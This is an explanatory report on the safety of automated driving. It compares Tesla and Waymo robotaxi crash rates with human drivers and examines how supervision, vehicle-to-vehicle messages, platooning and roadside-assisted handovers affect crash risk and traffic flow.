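Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with employees on board to monitor the cars. According to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, Tesla had reported 14 crashes involving the service by January 2026. Most involved only property damage. Tesla later revised its report of a July 2025 crash to say that someone had needed hospital treatment.

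Calculating a crash rate requires the miles driven, which Tesla does not report to NHTSA. SoylentNews' *Tesla 'Robotaxi' adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month*, a repost of an article from the news site Electrek, extrapolates from Tesla's earnings reports to estimate about 800,000 miles, which gives one crash for every 57,000 miles. It compares this with one police-reported crash about every 500,000 miles for drivers nationally and concludes that the robotaxis crash about eight times as often as human drivers.

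That comparison is unfair to Tesla because operators of automated vehicles have to report many minor contacts that a private driver would never mention to the police. Two of Tesla's five newest crashes, for example, were contacts with fixed objects at 1 and 2 mph. A better benchmark for human drivers comes from *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which put their police-reported rate in Austin at 3.48 crashes per million miles, excluding freeways.

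Counting all 14 of Tesla's crashes gives a rate of 17.5 per million miles, five times the human rate. But Teoh and colleagues judged that only 22% of earlier reports from automated vehicles described something a reasonable person would report to the police. If the same share applies to Tesla, about three of its crashes count, or 3.8 per million miles, which is close to the human rate. The true rate is probably between these two figures, because NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports just before Tesla's service began, so a larger share of Tesla's reports should describe crashes worth reporting to the police. Three crashes are also too few to give a reliable rate.

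These cars had monitors, which is harder to explain away. Any crash that a monitor prevented is missing from the count, so the software alone would presumably have done worse. The monitors also did not prevent every error by other staff. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two of the crashes happened while a remote operator was driving, based on descriptions that Tesla had previously kept confidential. In November 2026, Motorhead interpreted the newest federal data as showing that robotaxi crashes were still growing faster than miles driven.

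Tesla has since begun to remove the human supervisor. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports eight crashes in about two months. Comparing these cars with Tesla's monitored ones would at least keep the company constant, but it can't be done without the miles driven by each group.

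### Driverless Waymo cars

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so its crash rates can be compared with those of human drivers. The main peer-reviewed study, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covers 56.7 million miles. It sorts crashes into eleven types and compares each with police records. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections than human drivers. Waymo's own researchers did the peer-reviewed study, so an outside check matters.

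A newer study by Teoh and colleagues, funded by IIHS, was still a preprint in July 2026. They took the reports that NHTSA requires from operators of automated vehicles and removed duplicates, crashes on private land and crashes in manual driving, which left 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024. The three researchers then read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They kept 159 crashes, including doubtful cases. Of those 159, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. Human drivers had covered 222 billion miles in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways.

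| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |
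| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

A ratio of 0.32 means that Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate. Where the interval includes 1, as it does for cyclists and for being hit from behind, chance could explain the difference. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes. Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, but its overall rate is still 67% lower when the human rates are weighted by where Waymo drove.

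The weakest point is the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report. Before they excluded crashes on that basis, driverless Waymo cars had 372 crashes in the sample, or about 7.4 per million miles, which is above the human rate. The researchers excluded 308 of these. Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, which would mean that 139 of the 308 were wrongly excluded. Of all the crashes the researchers judged not reportable, 16% involved the police. Adding back that share of the 308 would give Waymo about 113 crashes, still about 44% below the human rate.

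Waymo has since extended its own count to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers on surface streets. The second figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected under the benchmark. That count is so small that, from chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human benchmark because people don't report 32% of theirs. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The larger sample also makes the result for cyclists clearer, with nine injury crashes compared with an expected 65.

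Waymo compared its insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. Its injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for the newest human-driven cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) argues that robotaxis are new cars and should be compared with other new cars that have modern driver assistance, which Waymo had already done in the second comparison. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap.

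Driverless cars have fewer injury crashes partly because many of them are empty. About half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that used a language model to classify crash reports, estimates the effect of this among the more severe crashes. Someone was injured in 66% of the crashes of human-driven cars and 28% of the driverless ones. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the second figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Fewer injuries are a benefit whatever the reason, but the part of the gap due to empty cars is not evidence that the software drives better.

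### Why the comparison does not isolate supervision

The three groups differ in many ways besides supervision, so these results do not show that cars are safer without supervisors. Owners use driver support on motorways, which the Waymo comparisons leave out. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Uber's 2018 prototype also had little in common with the software Waymo was running in 2024.

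Whether a crash report identifies a car as driverless depends partly on the company. Jang found that Waymo enters "none" for the operator of such a car, while Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless service in 2023, always entered a remote operator. The reports marked "none" therefore cover 455 Waymo crashes and only one other. Teoh and colleagues also judged 35% of Cruise's reports serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Waymo has remote assistants who help its cars when they request it, so comparing driverless cars with supervised ones compares kinds of supervision as much as it compares supervision with none.

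Companies also choose when to remove the supervisor. Waymo took the driver out where it judged the software good enough, so the driverless miles come from better software and more familiar roads. Companies are more likely to keep a test driver in the car when they are trying something new. Supervised cars could therefore have a higher crash rate even if their supervisors prevented many crashes.

In the IIHS data, the automated vehicle struck the other party in 17 of 105 reportable crashes of driverless cars, compared with 1 of 41 when there was only a driver in the vehicle to supervise. This difference hints that supervisors help, because a supervisor can brake before the car hits something but can do much less about a car coming from behind.

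That apparently large effect shrinks when 12 more crashes are included, in which both a driver and remote staff were supervising. The automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in three of these, which brings the supervised total to 4 of 53 crashes, or 8%, compared with 16% for driverless cars. Chance could explain a difference of that size, and the companies were not the same in both groups. The result is consistent with safety drivers preventing some collisions, but the evidence is much too limited to estimate how many.

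### Counting the crashes that supervisors prevented

Crash records leave out the crashes that human supervisors prevent. Developers who test with drivers can estimate how many there were by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Engineers rebuild the scene from what the car's sensors recorded up to the takeover, start the driving software just before the driver touched the controls, and let it continue as if nobody had intervened. If the simulated car hits something, they count it as a crash that the driver prevented, and can estimate the likely injuries from the speed and angle of the impact.

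Other road users might have reacted in several ways, so each takeover needs many replays. The share that end in a collision is the probability p that this takeover prevented a crash. Let A be the number of crashes that happened under supervision and C the number of those that a takeover caused. The estimated number of crashes without a supervisor is then:

A − C + the sum of p over all takeovers

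The net benefit of a supervisor is the expected number of crashes their takeovers prevent minus the number their takeovers cause. Estimating the second number requires replaying the real crashes that followed a takeover to see whether the car would have done better alone. A study that replays only the successful takeovers leaves out the crashes supervisors caused, so it can overstate their benefit.

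Small errors in p, the average chance that a takeover prevented a crash, can greatly change the estimated crash rate of the software alone. Suppose test cars drive a million miles with 200 takeovers and four crashes, none of them caused by a takeover. If p was 1%, the software alone would have crashed six times, which is somewhat above the human rate in the IIHS study. If p was 5%, it would have crashed 14 times, more than three times the human rate.

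The simulation has to estimate what would have happened if the human had not taken over. The real log records how a cyclist responded to a car that a human was braking, but not how the cyclist would have responded if the car had kept going. The simulation will produce fewer collisions if the simulated cyclist swerves skilfully than if they ride straight on. Developers can check such models against recorded near misses, but those are also rare.

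Perception is also difficult to simulate. Once the simulated car leaves the real car's path, it needs camera and laser data from places the real car never was. Engineers can generate these data artificially, or they can skip that step and give the software the correct position and type of every object. The second method is easier but hides perception errors. In the Tempe crash, the software never identified the object ahead as a pedestrian, but a simulation using this method would have given it that information.

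Outsiders can rarely repeat the exercise because the company owns the logs, the software and the simulator. The best test would be to predict the driverless crash rate from supervised miles, then remove the drivers and compare the prediction with the actual rate. But a company will remove the drivers only once its replays look good, and by then it has usually changed the software. The problem is worse for privately owned cars with driver support. Owners take over because they see danger, are impatient or have missed a turning, and the public crash reports leave out takeovers that ended well.

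### Conclusions that survive these limits

The firmest conclusion is that Waymo's driverless cars had fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers on surface streets in the studied areas combined. Independent researchers using different methods reached the same broad result as the company, and only very large errors would reverse it. The evidence on fatal crashes is much weaker. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison had about 0.02 fatal crashes per million miles, so 50 million miles of average human driving would produce only about one. We can therefore infer very little from Waymo having none in the study period.

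So a car can have a low crash rate without a person in the driver's seat, but only if its system can do all the driving within its operating domain and remote staff can help when it gets stuck. Unlike a Waymo, a Tesla with driver support does not meet these conditions, so removing its supervisor would almost certainly raise its crash rate.

Crash records give no good reason to think that driver support supervised by the owner adds safety beyond automatic braking. They also don't show that it makes ordinary driving more dangerous. The evidence that automatic emergency braking prevents crashes is much stronger. It cut front-to-rear crashes by 49% in the Nissan Rogue, and it works whether or not anyone is supervising.

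Companies already have records that could reduce most of the remaining uncertainty. Teoh and colleagues recommend that operators report their miles by month and place, separately for driverless and supervised driving, and that crash reports distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. If companies also had to report takeovers and their replays, researchers could begin to estimate what supervisors prevent. Until then, researchers cannot tell how much of a supervised car's low crash rate is due to the software and how much to the supervisor.

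## What happens to the driver's role when vehicles warn one another directly?

Direct messages between vehicles can give a human driver more time to brake if the driver is the one who acts on them. If the car acts on them instead, vehicles can follow one another so closely that no driver could brake in time.

### Warnings that leave the braking to the driver

Suppose three cars are driving in line on a motorway and the first brakes hard. The second car blocks the third driver's view of the first, so the third driver starts to react only when the second car's brake lights come on. If the first car broadcasts that it is braking, both drivers behind it can get a warning at almost the same moment.

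The message can include how hard the sender is braking, as well as its position and speed. The receiving car determines whether the sender is ahead of it in the same lane and, if so, calculates how hard its own driver would have to brake. It can sound a warning once the required braking passes a set threshold. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 60 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 6 m/s². It stops after 75 metres, so the driver behind has 135 metres in which to stop. A driver who reacts after one second has travelled 30 metres by then and needs to brake at 4.3 m/s². A driver who takes two and a half seconds needs to brake at 7.5 m/s², which is close to the limit for many cars even on a dry road.

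A simpler measure, time to collision, divides the gap by the closing speed. It works badly here because the closing speed is still zero when the front car starts to brake, which makes the time to collision infinite. A system that uses how hard the front car is braking can give a warning before a speed difference builds up.

A low threshold gives earlier warnings but also more false ones. Satellite positioning can be off by a metre or two, and a lane is only about 3.5 metres wide, so a car braking for an exit in the next lane can set off a warning. Suppose that for each car that brakes hard directly ahead, a driver passes 50 braking hard in other lanes. If the receiver places one in ten of those 50 in the driver's lane, five out of six warnings will be false, even if every message is accurate about everything else. A driver who has learned this will probably look before braking, which uses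 up some of the time the warning saved.

Road trials are better at showing how drivers respond to such warnings than whether the warnings prevent crashes. The US Department of Transportation began a large trial in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 2012, with nearly 3,000 vehicles. If each vehicle covered 12,000 miles in a year, together they would have about 145 police-reported crashes at the human rate in the IIHS comparison. A V2V warning could help only where both vehicles had radios. If one car in twenty on the local roads had a radio, warnings could help in at most about seven of those crashes, too few to measure an effect.

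Researchers use simulations to estimate how warnings between vehicles affect crashes. In *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*, Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues simulated emergency braking on a motorway at an average of 130 km/h. They assumed that drivers react in 2.5 seconds without a warning and 0.75 seconds with one. Without warnings, the delays add up along the line, so the third driver starts braking five seconds after the first. When the first car sends a message directly to the third, the delay is less than 0.9 seconds.

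Collisions fell by half when 55% of cars had V2X, which lets vehicles warn one another by radio. The same reduction required 66% of cars to be equipped when warnings came only from their own sensors, and 45% when they had both systems. V2X did better than sensors when many cars were equipped, because a sensor cannot detect a car hidden behind another one. It did worse when few were, since both cars need a radio. If 10% of cars have one, only about 1% of pairs can exchange a warning. Europe's 2.5 million equipped vehicles are roughly 1% of the cars in the EU, so only about one pair in 10,000 can do so.

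The weak point of this simulation is its reaction times. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues assumed that every warned driver responds in 0.75 seconds, and their model has no false alarms that would make drivers hesitate. The true benefit is probably smaller, though warning the third car directly should still be an advantage.

### Cars that act on the message themselves

Ordinary adaptive cruise control measures the gap and the speed of the car in front by radar or laser. Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann, in *Characterization of Transient Communication Outages into States to Enable Autonomous Fault Tolerance*, use a standard control law for it, which amounts to:

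acceleration = [(lead speed − own speed) + λ × (actual gap − T × own speed)] / T

Here T is the time gap the car tries to keep, and λ sets how strongly it corrects an error in that gap. Suppose T is 1.2 seconds and the lead car begins braking at 6 m/s². After a tenth of a second the lead car is only 0.6 m/s slower, so the follower brakes at about 0.5 m/s². The follower brakes harder only as the difference in speed grows.

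With cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), the follower can respond to the full 6 m/s² as soon as the lead car's message arrives. This matters most in a long line of cars, because with radar alone each car's delay adds to the next one's, and a slight slowdown at the front can become hard braking at the back. A line is called string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass down it, and CACC can achieve this with shorter gaps than radar alone. *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2024) reports that field tests have cut the headway to 0.5 seconds, compared with one to two seconds for ordinary adaptive cruise control and human drivers.

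CACC controls only speed, so the driver still steers. Hasan and colleagues use "platoon" to mean vehicles that also steer themselves and keep a fixed distance, which may be as little as five metres. To do this, the vehicles need regular messages from both the leader and the vehicle directly in front. A person in one of the following vehicles can still watch the road, but at five metres they mostly see the vehicle ahead.

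### How much gap a human driver would need

Let two cars travel at speed v with a gap g between them. The leader brakes at b_leader and stops after v²/(2·b_leader). The follower carries on at speed v during a reaction delay t, then brakes at b_follower, so it needs v·t + v²/(2·b_follower) to stop. If the follower brakes no harder than the leader, it is never the slower of the two, and the gap keeps shrinking until it stops. To avoid a collision, the gap at the start has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances, so the minimum is:

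g = v·t + (v²/2)(1/b_follower − 1/b_leader)

If the follower brakes harder than the leader, the cars may be closest while both are still moving, and this formula can give too small a gap.

If two cars travelling at 30 m/s both brake at 6 m/s², the follower needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before it starts braking. At a headway of 0.6 seconds, the gap is 18 metres. An automated system with a delay of 0.2 seconds uses 6 metres of it and stops 12 metres behind the leader. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking needs 45 metres. By then, the leader is 9 m/s slower and about 11 metres away. Both cars now slow at the same rate, so the difference stays at 9 m/s (32 km/h) until they collide, 2.75 seconds after the leader began to brake.

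With equal braking, the formula reduces to g = v·t, so the delay must not exceed the time headway at any speed. Even the 0.75 seconds that Lucas-Estañ and colleagues assumed for warned drivers is too long for a headway of 0.6 seconds, and the average takeover in the simulator studies took 2.72 seconds. At such short headways, even an attentive driver cannot be the backup for emergency braking.

Unequal braking can use up more of the gap than the automated delay does. If the leader brakes at 7 m/s² and the follower manages only 6, the second term adds 10.7 metres, and the automated car stops with barely a metre left. If worn tyres or a heavy load reduce the follower's braking to 5.5 m/s², it needs a gap of 23.5 metres and hits the leader despite reacting in 0.2 seconds. One remedy is to limit every vehicle in the group to the braking of the weakest one, but then the leader takes longer to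 stop for whatever is in front of it.

### What has to replace the driver when messages fail

When a radio link fails, it usually loses some messages rather than all of them. Losses are more common in dense traffic, where many cars share the channel, and at the back of a platoon, which is furthest from the leader. Hasan and colleagues propose that each vehicle count how many messages in a row it has missed. At ten messages a second, four misses mean 0.4 seconds without a message. The vehicle uses the count to rate each link as good, fair or poor, and adjusts how it follows.

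| Link to the vehicle in front | Link to the leader | How the vehicle follows | Gap at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Platoon control | 5 m |
| Good | Fair | Platoon control with a wider gap | 6.25 m |
| Good | Poor | CACC | About 16 m |
| Fair | Any | CACC with a wider gap | About 20 m |
| Poor | Any | On-board sensors alone | About 35 m |

The last vehicle can drop back while those near the leader stay close and keep saving fuel. Dropping back when the link is only fair, before it fails, also leaves time to widen the gap. A vehicle that slows at 1 m/s² while the one ahead holds its speed takes nearly five seconds to widen the gap from 5 metres to 16. If it waited until the messages stopped, it would spend those seconds too close to rely on its sensors.

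Hasan and colleagues simulated a line of seven vehicles travelling at 100 km/h. The leader kept speeding up and slowing down, while 400 surrounding vehicles crowded the radio channel by each sending 50 messages a second. With a fixed gap of 5 metres, the last vehicle hit the one in front in three of five runs. Its messages arrived 0.43 seconds late on average, and a vehicle at that speed travels 12 metres in 0.43 seconds. With a fixed CACC gap of about 16 metres, there were no collisions in five runs. When the vehicles adjusted their gaps to the quality of the links, there were no collisions under any of the 13 pairs of thresholds for "fair" and "poor" links.

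The thresholds did affect how smoothly the platoon drove. When a vehicle treated 0.3 seconds of silence as a poor link, the last two vehicles kept switching between gaps of roughly 10 and 15 metres. Longer thresholds reduced this switching, which saves fuel, but a vehicle then waits longer before it drops back.

Even with a wider gap, the vehicles need a rule for how to brake if a hazard appears. If each brakes fully as soon as it receives the leader's message, a vehicle whose message is late will still be at full speed behind one that is already stopping. In synchronised braking, all the vehicles wait for an agreed time, long enough for the message to reach most of them, and then brake hard together. Hasan and colleagues improve on this by having the vehicles brake gently during the wait. The last vehicle has no platoon member behind it, so it brakes fully at once.

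They ran each method five times at each of 12 gaps. Braking at once performed poorly. Synchronised braking led to collisions in 12 of its 60 runs. The improved version led to collisions in two, and they attribute both cases to an unusually late message to the last vehicle.

At 100 km/h, a wait of 1.12 seconds takes the leader 31 metres closer to the hazard, and gentle braking recovers about 13 of these metres at best. The remaining 18 metres could decide whether the leader hits the obstacle, so the platoon protects its followers partly by putting the leader at greater risk. An early hazard message would ease this conflict by giving the leader distance to spare. Once the platoon has stopped, it waits for instructions to form up again or split up, which a control centre can send.

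The simulation is easier than a real road because all the vehicles could brake equally hard and none was on a slope. The number of runs is also small, and no collisions in five runs is compatible with a collision probability of up to 45% per run. The results are therefore better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for any claim of safety.

The driver is still not a usable backup when the vehicle falls back to on-board sensors. At 30 m/s, a gap of 1.2 seconds is 36 metres, but a driver with a 1.5-second delay travels 45 metres before braking. Emergency braking therefore has to remain automatic even in the last fallback.

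### Handing a platoon member back to its driver

Drivers will still need to take over at quieter moments, for instance to leave the motorway. Wang and colleagues expect problems even then, because a driver who suddenly has control half a second behind another car may feel unsafe and brake hard without thinking of the car behind, which is just as close. A false intervention would have caused the resulting crash, since the automation was keeping its distance correctly.

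Their solution is to share control for a while. The car carries out a weighted average of two commands:

acceleration = α × driver's command + (1 − α) × car's command

The weight α is the driver's share of authority. If α is 0.3 and the driver's input calls for braking at 6 m/s² while the controller's calls for 1 m/s², the car brakes at 2.5 m/s². The controller also predicts how the driver will respond to each of its possible commands and uses those predictions to choose one. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other reacts. During a gradual handover, α rises until the driver has full control.

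In simulations by Wang and colleagues, disturbances died out along a platoon of two automated vehicles as long as the drivers' share of authority stayed below 45.1%. With ten vehicles, the limit fell to 28.6%. The researchers recommend fewer than six automated vehicles and less than 40% human authority. Below that share, the platoon also avoided collisions when a human-driven car ahead of it braked hard, but it failed to avoid them when the drivers had most of the authority. Lengthening the transfer of authority from 5 to 30 seconds increased the time until the platoon settled only from 28.1 to 36.5 seconds.

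A handover has to end with the driver in full control, which exceeds the 40% limit. The limit can therefore apply only while the cars are close together, and the gap has to widen before the driver receives the remaining control. It would be simpler for the car to open the gap first and then hand over in the ordinary way, but it would need enough warning of the exit and enough room behind.

The study used a mathematical model in place of a human driver, and its simulation left out delays in communication and control. Real drivers may respond differently when the pedal has only part of its usual effect, and some may press harder. The study also focuses on takeovers that the car initiates. If the driver initiates one, the system grants the override immediately, so a startled driver who brakes unprompted would not benefit from shared control.

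Shared control also weakens justified braking. If a driver with 30% authority braked at 8 m/s² for an obstacle the car had missed, such as the garbage bag in the Volvo experiments, while the controller commanded a constant speed, the car would slow at only 2.4 m/s². The controller can't distinguish this driver from a panicked one by pedal input alone. Reducing the driver's authority is therefore easiest to justify when the reduction lasts only a few seconds, the gap is short, and the car can reliably detect obstacles by itself.

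### Human drivers around the group

When a driver from outside a platoon cuts in, the vehicle behind is no longer directly following the car whose messages it was using. If a car 4.5 metres long moves into the middle of an 18-metre gap, it leaves less than seven metres on either side, which is under a quarter of a second at 30 m/s. If the new car has no radio, the vehicle behind has to rely on its sensors, and for that it should have a gap of about 36 metres.

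Hasan and colleagues treat a cut-in as a hazard that can force the platoon to brake hard, though they do not simulate one separately. Cut-ins also make widening the gap less reliable as a fallback. Few drivers would try to enter a gap of 5 metres, but more would try to enter one of 35 metres. In dense traffic, if a vehicle drops back because of a poor link, another car may move into the space, and the vehicle would have to drop back again.

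Drivers joining a motorway cannot avoid such encounters. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Comparing Merging Behaviors of Drivers with Vehicles Equipped with Level 3 Automation* (2025) reports a simulator study in which 96 people each joined a motorway four times. Each time they met either a single automated vehicle or a platoon of three, five or seven, with gaps of 0.7 seconds between vehicles. At the speed limit of 55 mph (88.5 km/h), that gap is about 17 metres, and the platoon did not make room. The researchers asked participants to imagine they were on their way to an important doctor's appointment.

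Half of the participants drove manually, and the other half had a Level 3 car that could merge by itself. Within each group, half received a V2V alert about 100 metres before they could see the platoon. The alert gave the number of vehicles in the platoon and advised them to slow down and merge behind the last one.

There were 52 collisions, all in merges with platoons of three or more vehicles, and 18% of those merges ended in a collision. In nearly a third of the collisions, the participant's car had gone into the middle of the platoon. Alerts reduced the odds of a collision by 70%, and Level 3 automation reduced them by 79%. For a driver with a 30% chance of a collision without an alert, an alert would lower that chance to about 11%. A timely message can evidently help people who do all the driving themselves, at least when it includes advice on what to do.

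Some drivers used the alert in a way its designers did not intend. The odds of merging ahead of a platoon rather than behind it were about 15 times higher with an alert than without one. The estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2 to 102), and only 8% of merges with platoons were ahead of them. The Federal Highway Administration suggests that these drivers preferred speeding up to slowing down for the whole platoon. This may be safer than squeezing into the middle, but it means that a warning about a platoon can also prompt drivers to speed up to get ahead of it.

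Participants in Level 3 cars took over in 65 of 192 merges, or about a third. Neither the alerts nor the size of the platoon predicted when they took over. Afterwards, some said they had expected the car to merge sooner or to change speed less abruptly. The researchers had programmed the car to merge near the end of the entry lane, so a driver who did not know this could easily conclude that it was not going to merge.

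Some of these takeovers were probably false interventions, because the car was designed to let the platoon pass and join behind it. The collision analysis does not separate out the merges in which the driver took over, so it is unclear how many of them ended in a collision. If the automation always merged as designed, any collisions in the Level 3 group would have followed a takeover. For drivers who did not take over, the benefit of the automation would then be larger than the reported 79%.

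The collision rate should not carry over to real motorways. A simulated crash hurts nobody, and the participants were under time pressure. The platoon also held its gaps however close the merging car came, which real vehicles with automatic braking would not do. The researchers found the number of collisions surprisingly large. They suggest a further experiment in which the platoon opens a gap in its middle for a joining car. The automated vehicles, which already exchange their speeds, would then adjust their spacing, and the human driver would no longer have to fit into a 17-metre gap.

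## Can roadside infrastructure make handovers to drivers safer?

Roadside infrastructure can probably make handovers safer by spreading them along the road and finding each car a place to stop if its driver does not respond. But the evidence comes from simulations and small trials, and shows little about how ordinary drivers would react.

Vehicles that exchange messages only with one another can keep their distance or arrange a merge, but no single vehicle has information about every car approaching the same roadworks. A roadside unit can collect that information and send each car different advice.

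### When many cars reach the same limit

Suppose roadworks close one lane of a two-lane road, and a popular Level 3 system can't drive through them because the lane markings have changed. Every car with that system reaches the edge of its operating domain and issues its takeover request at the same point. TransAID, an EU-funded research project, set out to study what happens when several vehicles have the same problem in the same place.

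Drivers steer least steadily just after they take over. *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (Coll-Perales, Schulte-Tigges and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which drivers needed about 10 seconds to steady their steering after predictable handovers, and 35 to 40 seconds when handovers came at irregular intervals. A car at 60 km/h covers nearly 600 metres in 35 seconds, so several unsteady drivers may have to merge into the open lane together. If a driver does not respond to the handover, their car may stop in that lane and block everyone behind it.

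Handovers can disrupt traffic even if every driver responds. A Level 3 car may slow down after issuing the request, to widen the gap in front and give its driver more time. The cars behind it then have to slow as well, and they have to brake harder or earlier when they widen their own gaps. A lane carries 1,800 cars an hour if one passes every two seconds, but only 1,200 if wider gaps increase the interval to three seconds. In simulations of a two-lane motorway, Alms and Wagner (2025) found that unmanaged handovers cut capacity by up to 2,000 vehicles an hour, or about 60%, when almost all the vehicles were automated. The effect became pronounced once 10–20% of vehicles were at Level 3.

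### How a roadside unit spaces out the requests

Coll-Perales and colleagues built a roadside unit and an automated car to test a remedy. The car broadcasts its position and speed in the usual awareness message. The researchers added the car's current automation level, because without it the roadside unit could not tell which cars would need to hand over control to their drivers.

The unit then selects a free stretch of the emergency lane where the car could stop and calculates how far before it the car must ask its driver to take over. At 60 km/h, the car travels 166 metres during the 10 seconds the driver has to respond. It needs another 150 metres to slow to 20 km/h, the speed at which it parks. The unit adds 15 metres to allow for uncertainty about how the car brakes. If the free stretch begins 150 metres before the roadworks, the car therefore has to issue its request at least 480 metres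 before them.

That is the latest possible point, and the unit may choose an earlier one. In the version that spreads handovers out, the unit picks a random point between the car's current position and the latest point, so two cars travelling close together will usually hand over at different places. The unit then sends the car a manoeuvre coordination message with the place for the request and the location of the free stretch. The car replies to confirm whether it is following the advice, and the unit can send new advice if it isn't.

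The car issues the takeover request when it reaches the chosen point. If the driver does not respond within 10 seconds, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, moving into the free stretch and stopping there.

The same message can carry advice on speed, lane or gaps. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's service for publishing research results, TransAID also used such advice to prevent handovers. A car that receives a path through the roadworks may not need its driver. Motorway traffic that receives speed and lane advice can open a gap for automated cars joining from a slip road. Preventing a handover is better than managing one if the car can follow the advice safely.

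### Fifty runs on an airfield

Coll-Perales and colleagues tested the system on a runway at Griesheim in Germany, with one car and imaginary roadworks. They assumed the driver never responds, so every run ended in a minimal risk manoeuvre. For comparison, in some runs the car received only a standard hazard message, which made it issue the request 500 metres before the roadworks. It then had to find a free space with its own sensors. The researchers also calculated the results for every possible position of the free spaces.

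| What the car receives and does | Stopped safely on the runway | Calculated, one free space | Calculated, two free spaces | Where it stops in the lane if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard message, no search for a space | 12.5% | 5.5% | 13% | 161 m before the roadworks |
| Hazard message, 50 m search | 50% | 16.5% | 33% | 110 m before |
| Hazard message, search up to the roadworks | 62.5% | 33.5% | 62.3% | 2 m before |
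| Individual advice | 100% | 100% | 100% | Did not fail |

The car with only a hazard message did badly because it had already passed many of the spaces by the time it had slowed enough to park. Searching for longer helped, but when the search failed, the car ended up right in front of the roadworks, where it is most likely to block the traffic completely.

The 100% result came from conditions easier than those on a real road. The roadside unit had no sensors for finding free spaces, so the researchers gave it their locations, and at least one space was always free. On a real road, a van could park in the space after the unit had assigned it. The test car also did not have to react to other vehicles. The runs therefore show that a real car can receive the advice and stop in the right place, but not how often a real roadside unit would have a space to offer.

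Spreading out the requests also has a drawback. A car that makes its request early may still be far from its space when the 10 seconds run out. In the worst case, the car drove 280 metres at 20 km/h, which takes 50 seconds and could surprise the drivers behind. The researchers also tried a version in which the car kept driving at 60 km/h until it had to slow down for the space. This nearly eliminated the slow driving, but they acknowledge some risk in letting a car continue at full speed after its driver has failed to respond. It seems the better choice as long as the car is well inside its operating domain, because the automation can handle that stretch of road.

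The imagined driver never responded, so the trial could not test how people react to a request that comes long before they can see its cause. On the runway, the earliest possible request was 700 metres before the roadworks, or 42 seconds at 60 km/h. A driver might mistake such an early request for a false alarm unless it includes a reason, as Liang and colleagues warn.

### Effects on conflicts and traffic flow

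A test with one car on a runway cannot measure effects on traffic, so Coll-Perales and colleagues rely on earlier simulations to estimate them. In those simulations, spreading out handovers raised the number of vehicles getting through by 20% and average speed by 120%, and cut the probability of a time to collision below three seconds by 88%.

Those are large benefits, but some of the simulations did not model radio messages, so no advice could arrive late or go missing. When TransAID later included realistic communication, the results changed, and it found that the traffic-management software has to allow for occasional lost messages.

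A newer simulation supports a more cautious view. In *Investigating Traffic Effects of Control Transitions in Level 3 Conditional Driving*, Alms and Wagner (2026) modelled a two-lane carriageway of a German motorway and calibrated ordinary traffic to detector data from that road. They used a handover model that Lücken, Mintsis and colleagues developed for the traffic simulator SUMO in *From Automated to Manual*. The automated cars drove themselves at up to 100 km/h until they approached a zone where automation was not allowed. Alms and Wagner compared traffic with no handovers, with handovers bunched at the edge of that zone, and with handovers that a roadside unit spread out. They ran the simulation ten times for each mix of vehicles.

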